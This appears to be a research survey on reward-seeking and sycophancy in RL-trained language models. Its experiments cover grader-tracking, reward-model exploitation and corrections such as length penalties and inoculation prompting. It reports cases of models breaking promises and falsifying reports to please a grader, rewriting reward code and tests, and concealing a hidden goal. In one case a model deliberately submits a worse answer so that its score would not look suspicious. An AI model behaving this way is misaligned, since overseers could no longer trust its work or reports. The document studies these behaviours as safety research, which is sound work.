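Ratings from a model's own users are more likely to favour reward-seeking, because users' messages often reveal what they like. If half of the users reward agreement and the other half reward criticism, always agreeing succeeds only with the first half, while a policy that infers what each user wants could succeed with both. Different users then have the same effect as different environments. A user's irritated reply also helps the model predict the rating, much like a payout from one of the slot machines.

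Optimising against human feedback favours a strategy better described as seeking approval than as seeking reward. Seeking approval requires an understanding of the user but not of the training process, and text about people trying to please each other is far more common than text about reward functions, so approval-seeking is probably more likely at the start of training. The two motivations would lead to different behaviour where the reward model misjudges what the user likes. A reward-seeking model that knew of the error would exploit it, whereas an approval-seeking model would still give the answer the user liked.

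A model trained on both kinds of feedback might also learn to treat them differently. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, suggests that models which follow automatic graders to the letter only partly carry this habit over to tasks that people judge, because they can tell the two apart. If so, removing general knowledge about graders from the training data could backfire. The habit would still earn reward, but the model would have less reason to associate it with automatic graders, so it might spread to work done for people. Puria offers this as one possibility, not the most likely outcome.

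## What do experiments show about models tracking their grader?

A high reward doesn't show whether a model is trying to do its task or to please its grader, because both motives lead to the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards doing the task. They lead to different behaviour only when the model believes the grader will reward something other than what the user or developer wants.

A model's stated reasoning doesn't settle whether it is tracking its grader. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) gave two checkpoints from a training run of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, tasks designed to reveal an interest in the grader. The checkpoints wrote about a grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at one in 39–42%, so in at least 7% of transcripts they took such actions without writing about a grader. Models can also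 reason about a grader and then do something that doesn't follow from that reasoning.

Researchers can instead put a conflict between the user and the grader into the prompt. In one example from Højmark and colleagues, a user asked a late o3 checkpoint for a random odd number, while stray metadata described a grader that rewards even ones. The model returned 4. But a capable model may recognise such a prompt as a test. Another model sided with the user but said it did so because graders would reward this, so its answer looked like loyalty to the user even though its stated motive was the one the researchers were looking for.

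### Changing what a model believes

Højmark and colleagues changed the model's beliefs through training to avoid alerting it. They had a language model write thousands of articles, memos and papers set in a world where an OpenAI program that grades code prefers a certain style. They then fine-tuned the model under study to predict this text. The documents describe what the grader rewards but never show an AI system adapting to it, because the model could then simply imitate what it had read.

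Early versions of the test failed because they described only one party's preference at a time. For example, the team built a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it that European Union law favoured a particular style. The model adopted the style, reasoning that the leadership must support EU law. Similarly, a model that is trying to help users might copy the grader's taste because it assumes that users share it.

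The final version sets the grader against a second party, which is either users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. One copy of the model learns that the grader $G$ rewards some feature $f$ and that the other party $D$ wants the opposite. A second copy learns the reverse. If $R$ is the rate at which a copy's code shows the feature, then

$$\text{grader gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

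Suppose the feature is double rather than single quotation marks, and the other party is users. If the first copy uses double quotes in 70% of its programs and the second in 40%, the gap is +30 points, and the model follows the grader. If the figures are reversed, the gap is −30 points, and the model follows users. A model with only a general preference for double quotes uses them equally often in both copies, so its gap is zero.

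The team mostly used the difference in log-odds, because a gap in percentage points can't grow much when a feature is nearly universal or nearly absent. Rates of 70% and 40% are 30 points apart and differ by 1.25 in log-odds, since their odds differ by a factor of 3.5. Rates of 99% and 95% are only 4 points apart but differ by 1.65 in log-odds, since their odds differ by a factor of 5.2.

### Grader-following over the o3 run

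Højmark and colleagues took four checkpoints from an o3 capabilities training run with no safety training. They used three coding style choices that have no right answer: compact list expressions or explicit loops, single or double quotes, and handling errors or stopping at them. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of six pairs of parties, three style choices and two directions, for 144 in all. They tested these copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

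On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest, whether the other party was users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. In pairings without the grader, such as users against leadership, the gaps stayed flat or changed comparatively little. If training had only made the model more responsive to claims about authorities in documents, those gaps should have changed too.

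Even if the preference for the grader stayed constant, it could show up more clearly in a later checkpoint that remembers the documents better, or that reasons for longer and so has more chances to recall them. Højmark and colleagues examined these possibilities and found that neither adequately explained the rise. The rise was pronounced on short Python problems, but smaller and sometimes uncertain on tasks that combined code with a moral dilemma, and on realistic programming exercises in which the model works as an agent. The researchers don't know why, though the models may have recalled the documents less often on those tasks.

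### Honesty that depends on the grader

The team also tested honesty, because quotation marks matter little in themselves. In one coding task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish the work. One set of documents said the grader rewards completing tasks at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other set swapped the two preferences.

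| o3 checkpoint | Promises broken if the grader rewards completion | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.21 |

Believing that the grader rewards completion roughly doubled the early checkpoint's odds of breaking the promise and multiplied the late checkpoint's odds by about 68. The same fine-tuned copies showed a similar pattern on a second task, in which the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies regulatory reports.

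Before this fine-tuning, the late checkpoint already broke its promise close to 87% of the time. The belief that the grader rewards completion therefore barely changed its behaviour, and most of the gap came from the belief that the grader rewards honesty. In that condition, the documents also said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished, so the model was keeping its promise against its developer's supposed wishes. Tracking the grader can thus make a model honest, but only while the model believes the grader rewards honesty.

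The honesty test has some weaknesses that the style tests don't share. Its documents describe situations much like the test, and leadership was the only party opposed to the grader. A model might also treat the grader as better evidence of what OpenAI really wants than anything its leaders say, in which case following the grader would be misguided obedience. This explanation works less well for the style tests in which the grader disagreed with users.

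All these documents describe an automatic grader of code. Højmark and colleagues show that reinforcement learning can make a model more sensitive to such a grader, but they did not compare a model before and after training on human ratings. Their method could be adapted to do this by teaching one copy of a model that raters reward flattery while users want candour, and another copy the reverse. If RLHF widened the gap between the two copies' behaviour, that would be evidence that the model had begun to track its raters.

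### Checks on models with known dispositions

A method that always pointed to the grader would produce many of the same results, so the team tested it on models trained to please a known party. It fine-tuned three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, one to please users, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method identified the right party every time. For example, when the documents gave the grader and users conflicting preferences, the grader-pleasing model showed an 81-point gap in its choice between list comprehensions and loops.

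The user-pleasing model was a partial failure, because on the other three sets of tasks it leaned slightly towards the grader when the grader and users disagreed. Højmark and colleagues attribute this more to the model than to the measurement, since the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader and the training to please users had worked least well. The model had still moved towards users compared with the original, which suggests that a change in the gap is more reliable than its absolute size.

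A further check used two models that Redwood Research had separately trained to cheat on coding tests. On the choice between list expressions and loops, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that had learned to cheat. The same kind of training raised the gap from 2 points to 15 for Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model that Redwood had judged to have learned the cheating less thoroughly. The documents never mentioned the exploits that either model had learned, so the increases are hard to explain as a narrow habit of fooling tests.

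OpenAI released the original model, gpt-oss-120b, as a finished product, so some sensitivity to the grader can survive a full training pipeline, as its 33 points show. The cheating models earned their rewards from automatic checks, however, so the rise to 86 points isn't evidence that flattering human raters would have the same effect.

According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic's monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's activations detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it. When Anthropic suppressed the internal representation of a grader in Claude Fable 5, the model's training reward fell and its behaviour changed, mostly in style and presentation. A model can notice its grader without trying to please it, but the Fable 5 result shows that the representation had some influence on the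 model's behaviour.

### The attempt on OLMo 3

In December 2026, vigji tried to repeat the o3 experiment on OLMo 3 as a project for the ARENA training course, comparing checkpoints from before and after RLVR, and found no such rise. The results may differ because OLMo 3 had less reinforcement learning than o3, probably on fewer kinds of task, so tracking the grader had less chance to increase its reward. *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* gives some support for this explanation. It measured how often the models mention that someone may be evaluating them. Two 32-billion-parameter versions differed only in about three extra weeks of RLVR, and the one with more training mentioned this possibility roughly twice as often. Noticing an evaluation is different from trying to please the evaluator, but a longer RLVR stage might have affected both.

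OLMo 3 may also have learned to follow the grader before RLVR began, from its SFT data, since some of the models that wrote that data had probably been through reinforcement learning. In that case, the gap would be large both before and after RLVR, and comparing the two would show no rise.

Or the documents may not have influenced the model while it was coding. In early experiments, Højmark and colleagues found that a model could reliably answer questions about the new beliefs but often failed to use them in a task. Such a model has a gap near zero whatever its motives are. The method also requires the "grader" in the documents to match the model's own concept of what scores it, and a description that fits an OpenAI model may fit OLMo 3 badly.

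The effect varies so much between models that a small rise would be easy to miss. Kimi K2.5 gained only 13 points from training that taught it to cheat, and ordinary RLVR should usually have a weaker effect. The failure to replicate counts against the idea that any RLVR stage will noticeably increase reward-seeking, but it doesn't overturn the o3 result.

In the OLMo checkpoints, mentions of evaluation stood at about 1% during pretraining, rose substantially with SFT, fell sharply with DPO and rose again with RLVR. DPO is the stage most like training on human ratings, although other models supplied most of OLMo 3's comparisons. It may have made the model think less about evaluators, or merely taught it to stop mentioning them.

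### From flattery to tampering

In a 2024 experiment, Denison and colleagues trained a model on a series of tasks that led from political sycophancy to more serious exploits. One of the later tasks rewarded altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. The researchers then gave the model access to the code that computed its reward, which they had never trained it to change, and it rarely tampered with that code.

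The model rewrote that code in 45 of 32,768 attempts, or about 0.14%. In 7 of the 45, it also altered the tests that would have exposed the change. A comparison model that had not been through the series made no such attempt in 100,000 trials. Even a true rate of 0.003% would have given a 95% chance of seeing at least one, so the difference is very unlikely to be luck. The tampering was very rare even though the model had already practised exploits more serious than the flattery that human raters sometimes reward.

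Later models have interfered with grading more often, usually by reading the grader rather than rewriting it. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, o3 checkpoints searched for the grader or opened its code in up to a third of samples. Højmark and colleagues also cite a case in which Claude Mythos gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". These results come from very different tests, so they can't be combined with the 2024 result to show a trend.

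In 2025, Anthropic found that models which learn to cheat on coding tasks can also become misaligned in unrelated situations. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* partly reproduced this outside a company's own training pipeline, and one of its most misaligned models was a 7-billion-parameter OLMo. The worst examples came from models that were given a prompt during training, but some models trained on synthetic documents instead misbehaved more often overall. An OLMo model can therefore become broadly misaligned through reinforcement learning when cheating earns reward, even though vigji found no increase in reward-seeking from OLMo 3's normal RLVR. Neither line of work used human ratings as the reward that taught the model to cheat.

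### Exploiting a reward model's known errors

The experiment closest to RLHF involved a simulated reward model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues wanted a model whose hidden goal they knew, so that other researchers could practise discovering it. They chose the goal of doing whatever reward models score highly, even when the model knows users wouldn't want it.

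Researchers invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as preferring recipes with chocolate whatever the dish, or penalising advice to see a doctor. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents that described these errors as real research findings. They then gave the model supervised fine-tuning, followed by reinforcement learning that rewarded it for exploiting 47 of the errors. They removed fine-tuning examples in which any of the other five could have applied, and left those five out of the reward.

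Reading the documents alone hardly changed the model's behaviour. But during the later training, it began to exploit the five unrewarded errors as well as the 47 rewarded ones. For example, it ended poems with a stanza about the poem itself, because the documents said that reward models scored this highly. Models given the same later training without the documents showed much less of this behaviour. The spread to the five unrewarded errors therefore depended on what the model had learned about reward models, and practice on the other 47 made it act on that knowledge.

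The team also tested errors that the model first encountered in a prompt. The prompt contained several news articles, including one claiming that reward models favour code blocks, and a question about a different article. The trained model sometimes put a pointless code block into its answer about solar panels. To check that the model wasn't just becoming suggestible, the team compared this with articles that attributed such preferences to other groups, including mathematicians. The extra effect of attributing a preference to reward models was close to zero before the later training and grew during it.

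This is good evidence that a language model can learn to serve its reward model in general, beyond the behaviours that earned reward. It also confirms that asking a model about its goals is a weak test, because the researchers had trained this one to conceal its goal. Three auditing teams with access to the training data uncovered the goal. A fourth, which could only query the model, failed after more than 70 hours of combined work.

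Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the experiment on Llama 3.3 70B with DPO instead of reinforcement learning. They used the same documents, sampled several answers to each prompt and paired those that exploited the most errors with those that exploited the fewest. DPO made the model exploit both the trained errors and the five held-out ones. A model can therefore learn this goal from a fixed set of comparisons, without generating new answers during training. The contrast with answers that exploit few errors seems to matter, because SFT on only the answers that exploited the most did not generalise to the held-out errors.

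Before the team trained the Llama model to hide the goal, it would attribute its odd habits to biases in reward models. Afterwards, it almost never did. The team then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activations into simpler features. They found one feature that was active both when the model exploited several unrelated errors and when it processed the documents describing them. This suggests a shared mechanism, although in the original model the feature also responded to chemistry and other technical subjects.

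Ordinary RLHF shares some of these conditions. Published research describes reward models' bias towards length and flattery, so a language model can learn about real errors during pretraining, and ratings can then reinforce answers that exploit them. But Marks and colleagues rewarded dozens of unrelated quirks, which are easier to predict by recalling what reward models score highly than by learning each one separately. Human ratings mostly reward a few broad habits, so a model has less need for such knowledge.

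Before reinforcement learning, Marks and colleagues also used SFT on examples generated by a model that they had prompted to exploit the errors. This ensured that the model in training tried the behaviour often enough for the reward to reinforce it, but it could still learn the goal when they left SFT out.

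## What do attempted corrections reveal?

Developers have tried to reduce flattery, padding and cheating by changing the reward, the comparisons or the training prompts. Each attempt also tests an explanation of what the model learned. For example, if sycophancy grows because agreement earns a higher reward, removing that advantage should stop the growth. If padding is an isolated habit, a penalty on length should shorten answers without changing anything else.

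### The smallest penalty that stops agreement growing

Shapira and colleagues calculated how large a penalty on agreement has to be. They start from $\pi^*$, the policy that ordinary optimisation would produce. They then look for the policy closest to it in KL divergence that agrees with a false belief no more often than the base policy does. We can find it by splitting the divergence into three parts. If $q$ is the new policy's rate of agreement and $q^*$ is the rate under $\pi^*$, then

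$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) = \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, q^*) + q\,\mathrm{KL}_{\text{agree}} + (1-q)\,\mathrm{KL}_{\text{correct}}$$

The last two terms compare the policies within the agreeing answers and within the correcting ones. They are zero if the new policy keeps the proportions that $\pi^*$ has inside each group. The first term is smallest when $q$ is as close to $q^*$ as the constraint allows. If optimisation would have raised agreement, that value of $q$ is the base rate. So the best correction moves probability from agreeing answers to correcting ones without changing the proportions inside either group.

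Subtracting a fixed amount $\lambda$ from the reward of every agreeing answer does exactly this, because it multiplies all their weights by $e^{-\beta\lambda}$. By the covariance result, optimisation multiplies the odds of agreement by $m_1/m_0$, the average weight of agreeing answers divided by that of correcting ones. The penalty only has to cancel that factor:

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

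In the earlier prompt, agreement scores 1, correction scores 0.5 and the base policy agrees 30% of the time. The penalty is 0.5, which keeps agreement at 30% instead of letting it rise to 54% at $\beta = 2$. The penalty can differ from the reward tilt when scores vary within a group. Suppose all corrections score 1, while half the agreeing answers score 0 and half score 2. Both groups average 1, so the tilt is zero. But the exponential weights high scores more heavily, so agreement would still rise from 30% to 62% at $\beta = 2$. Preventing this rise takes a penalty of 0.66 at $\beta = 2$ and 0.86 at $\beta = 5$.

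The penalty stops agreement from rising above its earlier rate of 30% but doesn't lower that rate. Lowering it requires changing the earlier training, and *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) found that filtering a trait out of SFT data often works poorly. The penalty also needs a reliable detector of agreement, and it should apply only when the user is wrong. If a developer mistakenly applied the penalty of 0.5 when the user was right, a model's rate of agreement at $\beta = 2$ would fall from 90% to 77%. Optimisation could also exploit the detector's errors, for instance by teaching the model to endorse a belief through selective framing.

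In 2024, Papadatos and Freedman tried a simpler penalty, subtracting an agreement signal from the reward. Shapira and colleagues report that this reduced sycophancy under best-of-$N$ selection. The result fits the covariance account but is a weak test of it, because a penalty on agreement should reduce agreement whatever caused it. Shapira and colleagues prove that their own penalty changes the optimal policy as little as possible, but they haven't trained a model with it, so we don't know whether it preserves overall quality better than a cruder penalty.

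### When a length penalty changes more than length

A more informative test measures behaviour that the correction didn't target. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO against a public reward model. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points of reward for every 100 tokens in an answer, and trained four copies at each setting.

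| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average confidence stated by the model | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well stated confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty changed stated confidence and trivia accuracy, but not accuracy on multiple-choice questions. Without the penalty, confidence and trivia accuracy stayed where they were before training, so the penalty caused the changes, not reinforcement learning in general. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, because correcting one bias in the reward moves the optimisation pressure onto another feature.

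A small model shows why the pressure moves. Let $L$ be an answer's length and $C$ its confidence, both normally distributed under the base policy and measured in standard deviations from their averages. Their correlation is $\rho$, and the reward is $aL + bC$. The ideal solution then shifts the two averages by

$$\Delta L = \beta(a + \rho b), \qquad \Delta C = \beta(b + \rho a)$$

A penalty of $\lambda$ on length replaces $a$ with $a - \lambda$, which changes average confidence by $-\beta\rho\lambda$. Hedging takes words, so longer answers are plausibly less confident, which makes $\rho$ negative. Penalising length would then raise confidence, even though the reward for confidence hasn't changed. The next table uses made-up values of $\beta = 1$, $a = 0.5$, $b = 0.2$ and $\rho = -0.4$.

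| Penalty $\lambda$ | Shift in length | Shift in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.42 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.08 | +0.20 |
| 1 | −0.58 | +0.40 |

Without the length penalty, confidence does not change because the reward for length, which favours long, hedged answers, offsets the reward for confidence. A penalty of 0.5 exactly cancels the reward for length, so confidence rises.

The experiment supports only part of this explanation. Stated confidence rose by 4 points while trivia accuracy fell by 15, and shorter answers may also have lowered accuracy by leaving less room for reasoning. Lamparth and colleagues tested only one small model against one reward model. They also expected a link between length and sycophancy. Among 14,375 answers to Reddit posts whose writers the forum had blamed, those that endorsed the writer were about 125 characters shorter, after controlling for the model and the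 prompt. A length penalty might therefore favour endorsement, but sycophancy didn't change significantly in the training runs.

Checking the corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers would miss such side effects. In the small model, if the base policy's longer answers were more confident ($\rho = +0.4$), confidence would rise by 0.20 instead of 0.40 under the same penalty of 0.5. Only the base policy differs between the two cases. Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version of this. They construct four base policies for which every measurement on the fixed test set is identical, even if the test includes each answer's true quality. Optimising one policy then produces a clean success, optimising another produces a success with side effects, and optimising the other two produces bias substitution or overcorrection.

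They found a similar problem when they retested a published method that removes the correlation between reward and length. The average strength of the correlation across five reward models fell from 0.316 to 0.037 on a standard set of prompts. But that figure came from pooling answers to different prompts, whereas optimisation compares answers to the same prompt. On that comparison, the four strongest reward models gave higher rewards to shorter answers after the correction, and three of them had a stronger length bias than before. The team also surveyed 30 published corrections, none of which was reported in enough detail to rule out bias substitution.

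### Errors that several reward models share

If each reward model makes its own mistakes, an answer that fools one should seldom fool five, so averaging their scores ought to reduce overoptimisation. Suppose each model's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two models' errors have correlation $c$. The average of $k$ models then has an error variance of

$$\sigma^2\left(c + \frac{1-c}{k}\right)$$

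When $c = 0.5$, five models reduce the variance by 40%, and no number of models can reduce it by more than half. Eisenstein and colleagues encountered this limit in 2023. Their ensembles reduced overoptimisation, particularly when the members came from separate pretraining runs, but some reward hacking remained because all the members made similar errors. Reward models fitted to the same comparisons will also all score flattery too highly if the raters did. Ensembles are therefore better suited to reducing scoring errors than to correcting raters' mistaken approval, which calls for different comparisons.

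### Changing whose approval counts

Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* that models flatter people partly because training neglects everyone else the advice affects. If so, comparisons that take those people into account, rather than the user's approval alone, should make the model less likely to endorse bad behaviour.

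Their method has the model simulate the people involved. For example, a researcher asks whether it's all right to have an AI write their conference reviews. A frozen copy of the model picks three affected people, here the papers' authors, the organiser responsible for the reviews and the researcher's partner. The model being trained writes ten answers. The frozen copy classifies each answer as endorsing the user or pushing back, then judges whether the user and each of the three people would find that stance unacceptable. An answer that everyone accepts ranks above one that anyone finds unacceptable, and a variant of DPO trains the model on these pairs.

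The team trained and tested on four sets of prompts separately, with 1,000 held-out prompts in each.

| What the test measures (the target is 0 in each case) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsing a stated intention to do harm | 34.4% | 3.4% |
| Siding with a writer whom a Reddit forum had blamed | 75.0% | 34.1% |
| Clearing both parties when each tells their side of the same conflict | 62.9% | 26.6% |
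| Gap from the human rate of endorsement on general advice | 17.8 points | 8.0 points |

The first and last rows count only answers that take an explicit stance. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model took a stance on 16% of the harmful statements before training and 86% afterwards, so the training also made it much more willing to judge the user. On the Reddit posts, it more often blamed writers whom the forum had cleared.

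The team also trained a version to prefer neutral answers. It almost never took an explicit stance, but it still flattered users, accepting their framing and validating their feelings far more often than the model trained with simulated stakeholders. When a user admitted to cheating on a partner, it replied that the user's feelings were valid and did not address the cheating.

Since the training signal came from the model's own judgements, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues conclude that sycophantic models already have the abilities needed to correct themselves. But the model rarely used those abilities unprompted. To get enough critical answers, the team had to ask it to respond from a stakeholder's viewpoint or give it a rewritten version of the post. This fits the earlier point that training can only reinforce what appears in its data. Some models then learned from those answers to reply as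 if they were the injured party, complaining of their own hurt feelings, and the team needed an extra round of training to remove this.

The experiment supports the idea that the standard of judgement matters. But it used simulated stakeholders instead of human raters, so it doesn't show that comparisons from a more varied group of people would have the same effect. The simulated stakeholders may also reflect the model's own stereotypes.

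### The same behaviour, with permission

Inoculation prompting changes the prompt but not the reward. During training, the prompt allows or even requests the unwanted behaviour, and developers remove that instruction when they use the model. If the reward alone determined what a model learns, the instruction should make little difference to how the model behaves elsewhere.

In 2025 work at Anthropic, MacDiarmid and colleagues studied models that learned to cheat on coding tasks and also became misaligned in other situations. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues recount in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* that an inoculation prompt, which told the models that cheating was allowed, reduced this wider misbehaviour, including attempts to sabotage safety work. Cheating still earned reward, but it generalised differently with this prompt.

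One explanation is that permission changes what cheating implies about the model. In a simplified example, the model is playing one of two characters, an obedient assistant or a dishonest one, and the dishonest one starts with a probability of 2%. Without permission, the obedient assistant cheats 1% of the time and the dishonest one 50%. By Bayes' rule, one instance of cheating raises the probability of the dishonest character from 2% to about 51%. If the prompt allows cheating and both characters then cheat 50% of the time, the probability stays at 2%. This illustrates how reinforcing the same output could strengthen different tendencies depending on the prompt, although a network doesn't literally carry out the calculation.

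Earlier work had shown that fine-tuning a model on insecure code can make it misaligned in conversations that have nothing to do with code. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) added inoculation prompts to such data, and to other data containing obvious lies or the persona of Hitler. The trained models behaved well on standard tests, but were misaligned when given prompts that resembled the inoculation prompt, including some that were harmless and some that meant the opposite of it.

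Permission can't explain why an instruction with the opposite meaning would trigger bad behaviour. The models seem to have partly learned to associate misbehaviour with a certain form of prompt. The effect was weaker but still present when the models trained on their own outputs or on data that included reasoning. Anthropic's reinforcement learning probably does both, so these fine-tuning experiments may overstate the problem there.

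Ordinary data can hide misalignment in a similar way. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversations, fewer than 0.4% of its answers to standard test questions were misaligned. With a system prompt telling it to format its answer as a Python string, 22.3% were misaligned. Models trained on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 harmless conversations also misbehaved when a prompt contained cues related to code.

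These results show a limit to what a reward can determine. If every training prompt gives permission to cheat, a model that cheats only with permission earns the same reward as one that cheats at every opportunity. What the model does without permission depends on the associations it already had and on which features of the training prompts it connects with cheating.

### The same conversations, with a different reward

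A control experiment by Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI shows that the reward still matters. They asked whether good behaviour in a few situations would generalise as broadly as cheating sometimes does. A language model wrote realistic conversations in twelve domains, such as health, law and engineering, along with criteria for a good answer. The criteria covered 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. In one conversation, a user asks the assistant to back up a medical study it cited earlier, and the assistant should retract the claim because it can't verify it.

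These conversations made up 5% of one model's reinforcement learning run. A second model was trained with the same amount of compute on standard data alone. The first model scored higher than the second on 44 of 53 other evaluations of safety, honesty and health advice, and its average across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. After correction for multiple comparisons, 30 improvements and 3 declines were statistically significant.

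The control used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions. It didn't significantly improve results on any of ten representative evaluations, whereas rewarding the beneficial traits improved results on seven. Exposing the model to difficult situations and rewarding it for being helpful was therefore not enough to teach the traits. However, the control's reward wasn't based on human ratings, so it doesn't directly show what RLHF would have taught.

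When the training used only health conversations, the model improved on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, its score for avoiding reward hacking rose from 13.6% to 40.0%. Habits specific to medical advice would be unlikely to have this effect. Jagadeesh and colleagues suggest that many kinds of good behaviour depend on a few shared tendencies, such as honesty, so strengthening these in one domain can improve behaviour in others.

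Part of the improvement could come from caution. The trained model refused or partly refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the other model, and 2.7% of everyday requests, compared with 1.5%. But on questions that both models answered, the trained model still did better in 19 of 20 evaluations. The trained model might also have learned to recognise tests. On 16 evaluations built from real users' conversations, where this is less likely, it improved on 14, though the average gain was only 3.6 points.

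The training also made bad behaviour harder to induce. Prompting the model to play a careless medical adviser lowered its average score on health evaluations by 0.12, compared with 0.25 for the model trained on standard data. Later fine-tuning on bad medical advice also did less damage outside medicine, but that comparison was with a model that had not been through reinforcement learning, so the resilience may come from reinforcement learning in general.

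OpenAI didn't release the training data, so Samyani and Jozdien (2026) built their own from open models and tasks for *Beneficial Trait RL*. They trained GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight OpenAI model, for 100 steps, each with 16 answers to each of 32 prompts. OpenAI's main results held up. The model did better on the traits in domains left out of training and on other alignment tests, and it was harder to steer into bad behaviour with a harmful persona.

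The effects were much weaker in two other models, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning and Inkling-2-Small. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their synthetic conversations weren't good enough to teach these models much, and that newer models have less room to improve. The second explanation fits the earlier finding that a model learns slowly when its answers all get nearly the same reward.
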